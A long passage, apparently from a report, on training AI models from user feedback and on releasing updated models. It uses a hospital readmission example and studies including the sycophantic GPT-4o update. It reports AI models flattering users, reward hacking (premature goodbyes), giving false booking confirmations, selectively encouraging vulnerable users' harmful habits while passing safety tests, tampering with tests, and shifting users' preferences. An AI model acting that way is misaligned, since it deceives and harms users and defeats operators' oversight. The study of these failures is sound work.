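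The team then trained a model to make the responses that users had rejected less likely. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, the model solved 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same sessions. On one of the company's own benchmarks, success rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Leaving out the rejected responses instead lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, because even a failed session contains competent work.

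These results are better evidence of improvement than Cursor's acceptance rates, because the benchmarks scored the work itself rather than whether users liked it. But the Qwen team trained on a fixed collection of sessions, so the experiment did not test what happens when each new model changes the next round of feedback.

Praise seems to be a riskier signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts partly because giving them was more strongly associated with still using the chatbot a week later than giving a thumbs-up was. They trained a second model to predict whether a response would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the second model's average predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in live reaction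 rates.

The team then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts. Each version received at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

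The 28% rise meant about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that training produced up to 28% more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in helpfulness, and safety scores also fell somewhat.

The goodbyes were reward hacking, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues found these changes by reading responses, which they admit does not scale.

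The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Training on it mostly made the chatbot more cheerful, which may also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief.

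### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of training on user feedback happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

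OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

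OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that people in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The version was known internally as HH.

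The only warning came from people who had talked with the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to flatter users and prolong conversations. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and training had just rewarded the model for thumbs ratings. Higher approval would show that the training had worked, but not whether approval was the right thing to train for.

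The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

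The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and that these included GG. The company kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Users' complaints led the company to remove HH but not GG, so the rollback did not end the flattery.

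OpenAI promised several changes. It would:

- block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B results looked good;
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if users tire of flattery, but they may also stay satisfied with a flattering chatbot for years.

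OpenAI seems to have followed up on testing and announcements. In October 2025, it published results from new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and in January 2026 it announced a modest change to the default tone of GPT-5.2 Instant. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would now block a popular but sycophantic model. Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo from October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year, after the head of ChatGPT had said that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some of the model's remaining users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold, according to Fortune (2026). Training on those users' approval would presumably have brought back GPT-4o's manner.

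OpenAI released several changes together, so the episode does not show how much effect the thumbs ratings had. Sycophancy also has other sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the comparisons used for ordinary preference training also rewarded sycophancy. It also cites mixed evidence on whether sycophancy appears before any such training. An operator that stopped using thumbs ratings would still have to test for it.

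### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown a similar mechanism in a controlled experiment, published as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training. In each round, it held conversations, received positive or negative ratings, and was then updated to make highly rated responses more likely.

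The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which a harmful response could earn a better rating.

| Situation | What training produced |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encouragement |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | False confirmations, or attempts to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Advice that left out the risks |
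| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Strong agreement, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful responses appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the conversations about harmful habits with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

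To see why training would lead there, suppose, with invented rates, that vulnerable users approve of 40% of sound advice and 90% of encouragement, while other users approve of 80% of sound advice and 10% of encouragement.

| Response | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everybody | 40% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Encouragement for everybody | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
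| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Targeting vulnerable users raises overall approval by just one percentage point, but training still pushes the model to do it. An A/B test would show a small improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

Standard safety tests did little better. Sycophancy and toxicity scores often stayed about the same after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they did not differ from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful encouragement. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking case, however, the trained model replaced false confirmations with attempts to discourage users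 from travelling, which would be harder to detect.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can do if some users reward harmful responses, but it doesn't measure how many real users reward them. The researchers designed the situations to test for this problem. The background information also described vulnerable users as gullible, but the results held when the researchers removed that description.

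Later work with real users supports the milder findings. GPT-4o became more flattering, and Meta's chatbot picked up a phrase associated with hearts. Neither model was shown to single out vulnerable people, although both companies' tests reported averages, which could have hidden this. Sycophancy does vary by subject. A 2026 Anthropic analysis, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found it in 38% of its chatbot's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and treated both as exceptions. This doesn't show that user ratings caused the difference, but it suggests that operators should break their results down by subject and type of user.

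### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the operator collects and scores their behaviour. But they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. A model that hacks its reward in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users object because they want their work done, and their objections effectively serve as bug reports for the operator.

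The known cases only partly support this.

| Fault | What users could notice | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's broken tool calls | A step that didn't work | Cursor doesn't say |
| Composer's needless questions | Questions instead of code | Cursor monitored how often the agent made edits |
| Goodbyes from Meta's chatbot | Conversations that ended too soon | Researchers read the responses |
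| GPT-4o's flattery | Flattery, which many of them liked | Staff had doubts before release, and users complained publicly afterwards |
| False confirmations in the booking experiment | Nothing at first | The researchers could see that the booking had failed |

GPT-4o is the strongest example in favour of Cursor's argument, since public complaints led to a correction within days. But those complaints came in public posts. Users in the A/B test had approved of the same behaviour, and the ratings that OpenAI used for training and testing had favoured it.

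Users can expose a fault only if they notice it and mind it, and if the operator hears about it. A programmer notices when code doesn't run, but may miss a security hole or find it months after accepting the code, when the model has already been rewarded. A traveller with a false booking confirmation will be furious at the airport, but by then their good rating is already in the training data. In the hospital, nobody would notice if a model flagged too many low-risk patients, because most of them would take a place and stay well.

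People who notice flattery may also stop conversing with a chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who did so and then used it only for practical tasks. If that is common, later conversations and ratings would come disproportionately from people who like being flattered.

Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. This is true by definition, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want.

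An operator can also detect cheating in a simulation. The Qwen team reviewed how coding agents passed automated tests and found agents looking up the published solution or tampering with the tests. After the team began filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring the agents' behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share they solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Operators can inspect behaviour this way in training or live use, even if nobody complains.

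### Fast updates and slow ones

The strongest reason to train on live use is that simulations leave out the user. Cursor can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Another reason is that models can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and use tricks in the simulation to get a better reward, according to Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

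*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a system should keep learning whenever it receives feedback in a world too complex to master beforehand. Conditions change, partly because of the system's own actions, and a fixed model gets worse until somebody retrains it. One of the paper's examples is the ride service Lyft, which in 2021 began using live results to update how it matches drivers with passengers. Lyft reports more than $30 million in additional revenue a year and faster pickups. It tested the method by alternating between the old and new versions over time, because each match moves a driver and so affects later matches.

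Lyft's case is persuasive because a completed ride is close to what the company and its passengers both want. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to feedback that an operator can trust, but they include clicks and accepted suggestions, and the Cursor and Meta cases give reason to doubt those. A fixed model also doesn't always get worse quickly. The test version of Scotland's admissions score, discussed in the previous section, held up for three years without retraining.

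Fast updates are dangerous when faults take longer to notice than new versions take to release. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to recognise GPT-4o's flattery. On a five-hour cycle, nine more versions could have been released by then, each trained on responses to its flawed predecessor. If the outcome takes 30 days to measure, as hospital readmission does, 144 versions could be released in that time.

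Small losses can also accumulate unnoticed. If every update made a coding agent 1% less likely to edit code when it should, comparing each version with the previous one might never reveal the change. But after two weeks of updates every five hours, the agent would be only about half as likely to make those edits. The operator should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one, using measures that are not part of the reward.

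A slow schedule doesn't guarantee good judgement, however. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it knew of the testers' doubts before it launched the sycophantic update. Extra time helps only if an unfavourable finding can stop a release. Frequent updates help once the operator knows what is wrong, because it can then correct the reward and release a repaired version the same day. For an urgent fault, it is quicker still to switch back to an older version, which Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping ready.

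Operators can also limit continuous training to one part of a system. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. The router was trained continuously on signals such as users switching models, their preferences and measured correctness. A router only chooses between models, so it can't develop new ways to flatter people, but it could learn to send them to the more flattering model.

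Developers could also keep correcting the reward with help from experts. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested this by using experts' written comments to update the model that assigns rewards during training. With one small language model, the rewards became more accurate and harder to exploit over several rounds, but the study covered only two tasks. The result fits the Qwen team's conclusion that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and Cursor's experience of having to repair its reward repeatedly.

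Continuous training suits code suggestions because programmers judge enormous numbers of them, each within seconds, and can easily undo most mistakes. The hospital discharges about three patients in two hours, perhaps one of them with a flag, and must wait a month to learn whether they come back. The hospital can still read its nurses' override reasons every day and correct a wrong discharge date or a broken data feed at once, without letting each day's clicks change the model.

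## Releasing an updated model to people who know the old one

Suppose the hospital's analyst retrains the readmission model. The old model was right for 850 patients in 1,000, and the new one is right for 900. But the nurses have worked with the old model for a year and know some of the patients it gets wrong. Some of the new model's mistakes are on patients the nurses have learned not to check.

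### Counting the new errors

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 780 | 70 | 850 |
| Old model wrong | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The update corrects 120 mistakes and introduces 70. Compatibility is the share of cases the old model got right that the updated model also gets right, so here it is 780 ÷ 850, or about 92%. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define it as

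*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) × *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) ÷ Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)),

where *h*₁(*x*) and *h*₂(*x*) are the old and new models' recommendations for patient *x*, and *A* is 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one.

A compatibility of 92% is less reassuring than it seems, because it would be 90% even if the two models' errors were unrelated. The new model would then be right for 90% of any group of patients, including the 850.

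Suppose an experienced nurse recognises 100 of the 150 patients whom the old model gets wrong, decides those cases correctly without it, and follows the model for everyone else. Together they decide 950 of the 1,000 cases correctly. After the update, the nurse still decides the same 100 cases alone. Among the other 900, the new model is correct for the 780 patients whom both models get right and, if it corrects the usual four fifths of the old mistakes, for about 40 of the 50 whom the nurse used to miss. The total is 100 + 780 + 40 = 920. The nurse and the model together therefore get 30 fewer cases right than before, even though the new model alone gets 50 more right than the old one.

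The loss lasts until the nurse learns the new model's mistakes. A nurse who learned to recognise two thirds of those mistakes too would judge 967 patients correctly.

### An update halfway through a game

Bansal and colleagues tested this with paid online workers, who judged 150 objects in a game with help from a simulated AI. For each object, a worker could accept the AI's answer or have the computer work out the true one. Accepting earned 4 cents if the AI was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, while using the computer earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

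After 75 objects, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the AI still made errors on the same kinds of object. A second group got a compatible update, which limited the errors to a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, and the AI began to fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved results, but the incompatible one left people doing worse than they would have with no update.

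The payments made this outcome likely. Someone who knew exactly when to accept could earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. One wrong acceptance therefore cost as much as the update could add to earnings over 80 objects, and only 75 were left. An incompatible update might still raise earnings where mistakes cost less.

In another respect, the game was easier than the nurses' work. Workers saw the result after every object, while a nurse waits a month for an outcome and may never learn whether an enrolled patient needed the place. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that most participants still followed a language model more often than chance would explain after learning that it had argued for a false answer four times in a row. Reliance fell to about chance only when they also felt very confident in their own answer.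 This suggests that without such feedback, nurses could go on trusting an updated model for a long time in cases where they shouldn't.

### Training a model to keep its predecessor's correct answers

Ordinary retraining doesn't account for what the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, using real data on reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. The table gives the average compatibility over 500 runs.

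| | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

All six replacements ranked cases better than the originals, yet they got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the originals had got right. An update to an established model should do less damage, because the originals here were trained on only 200 examples and were weak. A more accurate replacement can get wrong 60% of the cases the original got right only if the original was right at most 62.5% of the time. For the hospital's update, that share could not exceed 12%, even if all 100 of its errors were on cases the original got right.

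To raise compatibility, Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The total is *L* + λ*D*, where *L* is the ordinary loss and *D* is the same loss counted only on cases the old model got right. If λ is 1, an error on one of those cases counts twice. At first, raising λ improved compatibility and reduced predictive performance only slightly, but further improvements in compatibility reduced it more. Two other penalties, which pushed the new model's probabilities toward the old model's, worked less well.

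Suppose training with the penalty produces a second candidate, which is correct for 890 patients and makes 30 new errors. If new errors count twice, the first candidate's error total is 170 and the second's is 140, so training selects the second. The table shows how the experienced nurse would do with each.

| | Old model | Most accurate update | More compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 850 | 900 | 890 |
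| Compatibility | | 92% | 96% |
| Nurse and model right at first | 950 | 920 | 943 |
| Nurse and model right after relearning | | 967 | 963 |

If relearning takes three months, the most accurate update results in 90 fewer correct decisions than the old model during that time, then about 17 more a month, so it ends its first year 60 ahead. The more compatible update results in 20 fewer during relearning, then 13 more a month, and ends the year 100 ahead. The most accurate update overtakes it only after two years. AutoML software that selects by accuracy alone would still choose the most accurate update. If the analyst stores the old model's answers for the test patients, they can also compare candidates on compatibility.

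### Scores without a cut-off

Compatibility as defined so far depends on the cut-off that turns a risk score into a flag. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which both models rank every patient perfectly, yet compatibility is 50%, 75% or 100% depending on where the operator sets the new cut-off.

Their alternative, rank-based compatibility, uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other didn't. It is the share of the pairs the old model ranked correctly that the new model also ranks correctly. In one example with 30 pairs, the old model ranks 26 correctly and the new one 28. The new model correctly ranks 25 of the old model's 26, so its rank-based compatibility is 25 ÷ 26, or 96%.

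Ötles and colleagues also built this measure into training. On intensive-care records, this raised rank-based compatibility by 0.019 (uncertainty range 0.005 to 0.035) without significantly worsening how well the model ranked patients by risk. The gain is small, but it seems to sacrifice little performance. Rank-based compatibility suits doctors who see the score itself. The hospital's nurses see only flags, so for them the original measure is more relevant, and moving the cut-off can be as disruptive as replacing the model.

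### When a supplier changes the model

An operator that builds on a supplier's language model usually cannot retrain it for compatibility. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, a more accurate Gemini model misjudged 5.7% of the cases that its predecessor had judged correctly. For another pair of Gemini versions, the figure was 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. An operator should therefore test its own instructions on each new version before switching.

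Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of new errors after updates to small open models, so that an operator could send risky cases back to the old model or to a person. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of the difference between the two versions' probabilities added useful information more often. No sign worked best everywhere, and all of them need access to a model's internal numbers, which closed models don't provide.

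### Testing whether the update is an improvement

AutoML software tries many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, but that score is partly luck. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) calls an update a false improvement if it scores better on the data used to choose it but no better on new data. When any gain was accepted, 12.5% to 25.6% of updates were false improvements across four collections of real data and one of simulated tasks. Of the gains of half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were false, compared with at most 4% of gains above two points.

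BRIDGE is an acceptance test that works as follows.

1. Divide the labelled records into three parts.
2. Choose the best candidate on two parts and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat until each part has served as the test.
3. Pool the three comparisons and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies by chance.
4. Accept the update only if at least 95% of the resampled gains exceed half a percentage point. Then choose the final candidate using all three parts.

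With this test, at most 1.7% of accepted updates were false improvements, but it kept only 34% to 80% of the worthwhile updates that the looser rule accepted. Reserving some records for a final check prevented false improvements about as well, but BRIDGE accepted up to 1.9 times as many updates.

The evidence is weaker for hospitals. In 12 clinical tasks based on past records, the share of false improvements fell from 20.0% to zero. But the tasks came from only six sources, and the difference was not significant when Sunaryono compared sources instead of tasks. The updates he tested were new cut-offs and blends of models, whereas a hospital would usually retrain its model on newer records.

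The hospital's update would pass a simplified version of the test. On 1,000 fresh patients, a gain of 50 has a standard error of about 14, so the lower limit is about 27 patients, above the required five. The standard error is smaller when the two models disagree about fewer patients, so compatible updates are easier to verify. An update with a gain of 15 patients would pass if it corrected 15 mistakes and introduced none, but not if it corrected 100 and introduced 85.

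Passing BRIDGE does not show that an update suits the people who will use it. BRIDGE does not measure compatibility, and the clinical updates it accepted raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000, although the hypothetical hospital has places for only 250.

### Running the two models side by side

The next step is silent running, in which the new model scores every patient but the nurses see only the old model's flags. This reveals faults such as missing data or far too many flags without putting patients at risk. It also lets the team compare the champion (the model in use) with the challenger (its possible replacement).

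That comparison can unfairly favour the new model. Suppose each model flags 250 patients, including 95 whom the other does not flag. Without help, 35 of the 95 patients flagged only by the old model would return, compared with 60 of the 95 flagged only by the new one. But the old model's patients get places in the programme, so only 17 or 18 of its 95 return, while all 60 of the new model's do. Even a new model that was no better than the old one would look better, so the analyst has to correct for the programme's effect, as in retraining.

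A live comparison avoids this problem. The hospital uses the challenger in some wards and the champion in others, then compares their readmissions. It should assign models by ward instead of by patient, because a nurse who saw flags from both models would struggle to learn the mistakes of either. If nurses followed every flag, the champion would lead to 125 readmissions per 1,000 patients and the challenger to 112 or 113. But the hospital would need about 21,000 patients, or 21 months of discharges, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if patients varied between wards. A video platform can run such a comparison quickly, but the hospital has to rely mainly on its acceptance test.

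### Releasing in stages

The hospital can still release the model on one ward first to catch serious faults. This stage should last more than a month, so that the first 30-day outcomes arrive before other wards switch. Meanwhile, the analyst can watch the number of flags and read the reasons nurses give for overrides.

The override rate can be misleading. The experienced nurse overrode the old model for 100 patients. The new model agrees with the nurse about 80 of those, so overrides fall from 100 to 20. The nurse seems to trust the new model more, but now makes 80 wrong decisions instead of 50.

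### Telling users what has changed

A notice could tell nurses that the model now catches most patients who live alone but misses more of those moving into residential care. This would help them more than "now 90% accurate", which does not tell them where to look. The analyst can search the 70 new errors for such patterns, although the errors may have nothing obvious in common.

Examples can also help users judge an update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 online participants corrected the moves of a simulated player in a simple game, and the software then proposed an updated player. Some participants watched both versions play in the situation they had corrected, and others watched them in a situation chosen to maximize the difference in scores. When the update made the player worse overall, 72.7% of the second group chose the better version, compared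 with 42.0% of the first.

Yet the first group gave its demonstrations higher ratings for showing how the feedback had changed the player. The hospital might make the same mistake if it showed nurses only that it had fixed the cases they complained about. It should also show them cases where the two models disagree and the outcome is known, including some that only the new model gets wrong. The participants were not experts, and their game was much simpler than work on a ward, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

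Another group received only a text notice and got every update automatically. A third of these updates did not improve the model, although all of them were based on users' corrections. A notice should therefore not imply that learning from feedback has necessarily made a model better.

### Going back to the old model

Before the release, the operator should decide what would trigger a rollback and who can order one. It also has to keep the old model supplied with current data, or that model won't be usable after a rollback. The old model may also have the same fault as the new one. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, the restored version was also too flattering.

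Rolling back an update can disrupt users more than the update did. Once the nurses have adapted to the new model, returning to the old one preserves 780 of the new model's 900 correct answers (87%) and introduces 120 errors, compared with 70 from the update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports the same asymmetry between language models. A rollback is therefore least disruptive in the first days, before users have adapted to the new model.

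Sometimes the right fallback is to use no model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites a hospital that had to switch off its sepsis alerts after the alert rate more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Changes in reasoning that users cannot see

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that updates create a distinct problem he calls update opacity, where even experts cannot tell why the current version gives a different answer from the previous one for the same input. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's details and get one diagnosis, then get a different one after an update for a patient who is alike in every relevant way. The doctor already had to weigh the system's judgement against their own, and now also has to weigh its current answer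 against its past one. A tired doctor may just assume that the newest version is right.

One objection is that human experts also change their minds, and that doctors often follow revised guidelines without knowing the reasons. Hatherley replies that people can answer questions about why their advice has changed, that small updates can change a model's answers dramatically, and that one model can affect far more decisions than one expert. The first reply is the weakest, since people can also give neat reasons that had little to do with their decision. But unlike the hospital's model, a guideline usually comes with published evidence that a doctor can look up.

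Hatherley finds the usual remedies incomplete. Ordinary explanations describe only the current version of the model. Explaining why two versions differ would address the problem directly, but such explanations would be approximate and might make users overconfident. "Update cards" listing changes in accuracy, training data and known limitations would describe the model in general, but the doctor needs to understand one patient's result. Compatibility reduces surprises, but measuring it requires known correct answers, and doctors have no agreed test even for sepsis.

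Hatherley therefore suggests that, until better remedies exist, models simple enough for people to follow may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. An AutoML user could restrict the search to such models. After an update, a nurse could then see that living alone adds three points to a patient's score instead of two, but still wouldn't know whether the change was right or which patients it would affect most. Hatherley's argument that updates harm decisions also relies heavily on an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people played a game that none of them had any expertise in.

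### Choosing how often to update

The simplest way to spare users from adjusting to a new model is to update rarely. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained models to predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on earlier records from two German hospitals, then tested them on later ones, up to 2021. The records covered about 370,000 cases. The models' ability to rank patients by risk did not change significantly, even during the pandemic. The predicted risks for delirium and sepsis became less accurate, but this made no significant difference to the models' estimated clinical usefulness.

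When a model still ranks patients well but its scores no longer match the observed risks, an operator can recalibrate the scores. If the adjustment keeps patients in the same order and the hospital still flags the same number, the nurses see the same flags and have nothing to relearn. Recalibration does not fix a model that has started to rank patients badly.

Retraining staff shortens the relearning period. Practice on old cases should focus on the kinds of patient for whom the two models' outputs differ. Bansal and colleagues doubt that busy experts can retrain for every update, and an operator may not be able to summarise a complicated change in a form people can learn.

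Notices and training therefore suit occasional large updates better than frequent small ones. In the worked example, the most accurate update takes more than eight months to make up for its early losses. A hospital that released such an update every three months would replace each model just as its nurses had learned where it fails.

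## Protecting users' judgement when a model adapts to them

Nurses adapt to a model by learning where it fails. A model that learns from their responses also adapts to them and may change them in the process.

Suppose the hospital's software adjusts to each nurse. It may learn what the nurse wants, such as a list of previous admissions beside each flag. It may also change what the nurse wants or believes. For example, a nurse who rarely sees flags on younger patients may come to think that they don't return. A nurse who always has a flag to go by may also get out of practice at judging patients without one.

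Overrides could fall and ratings rise in all three cases, so the hospital could not distinguish them from its usual records. It could learn more by switching the software off for a while. If the software had only adapted to the nurse's wishes, the nurse would decide as before. If the nurse's beliefs had changed, their decisions would shift in a consistent direction, and if they had lost practice, they would make more mistakes of every kind. Changed beliefs and lost practice can both reduce user autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs and make choices that reflect their own values and judgement.

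The evidence comes from chatbots, recommenders and medical imaging software, not from models built with AutoML.

### Why changing users can pay

The steering described earlier, in which a model makes the world easier to predict, can also affect people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news service that predicts clicks. Inflammatory articles might drive moderate readers away or change the interests of those who stay, making the remaining clicks easier to predict.

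A model trained in the ordinary way may never learn that it can score better by changing its users. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a learner that had to predict two random numbers, both zero on average. The best prediction for each was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict next time. With ordinary training, the learner did not pick up this wrong guess. They then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This often produced learners that made the wrong guess, because it made their later predictions easier and so improved the scores that determined which learners were copied. In a simulated news service, adding population-based training made readers' interests drift sooner, faster and further.

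When AutoML software tests candidates on past records, a candidate can't improve its score by changing users. But if an operator runs each candidate on live users for a month and keeps the one with the highest approval, the operator may select one that raised approval by changing the users. Methods that choose only settings may be less prone to this than population-based training, which also copies a learner's weights.

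### A two-month example

Suppose the hospital's software can show a flag in two ways. The record view opens the patient's history beside the flag, while the one-click view only offers a button to accept it. At first, a nurse rates the record view 7 out of 10 and the one-click view 5, because accepting a flag without reading anything feels careless. After a month of the one-click view, the nurse is used to it and rates it 10 and the record view 3. If the nurse spends that month with the record view instead, the ratings stay at 7 for the record view and 5 for the one-click view.

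| Ratings used to judge the two months | Record view in both | One-click view in both |
|---|---|---|
| Those the nurse gives at the time | 7 + 7 = 14 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| The nurse's original ones | 7 + 7 = 14 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| The ones the nurse ends up with | 7 + 7 = 14 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Software trained to maximise ratings over both months would choose the one-click view. Compared with the record view, it would lose two points in the first month and gain three in the second and every later month. Switching views after the first month would give a total of only 12 or 8, depending on which view came first. Software trained to maximise ratings over a single month would keep the record view, which would score 7 rather than 5.

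Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a system that plans far enough ahead will always change a person's preferences if the changed person gives higher ratings on average. The proof covers simple cases where the person can have two sets of preferences and cannot go back to the first. Planning less far ahead is only a partial solution, because a system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which earns clicks today but loses trust later. A system that looks further ahead may not.

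The table also raises the question of whose preferences should count. The ratings would be the same whether the nurse had become complacent or had realised that the model is usually right and the history adds little. Carroll and colleagues make the similar point that retelling an example without changing its mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable.

If only the later preferences count, a system can win approval by changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary training on human ratings, where people judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. But counting only the earlier preferences can keep people stuck with them. A therapy chatbot trained on what a client wanted at the start might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the client would otherwise have come to question. Satisfying earlier preferences can also make people unhappy.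 In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person's preferences counts. The most cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as doing nothing. If doing nothing means keeping the record view, the nurse's original preferences would rule out the one-click view. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each rule either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

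### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

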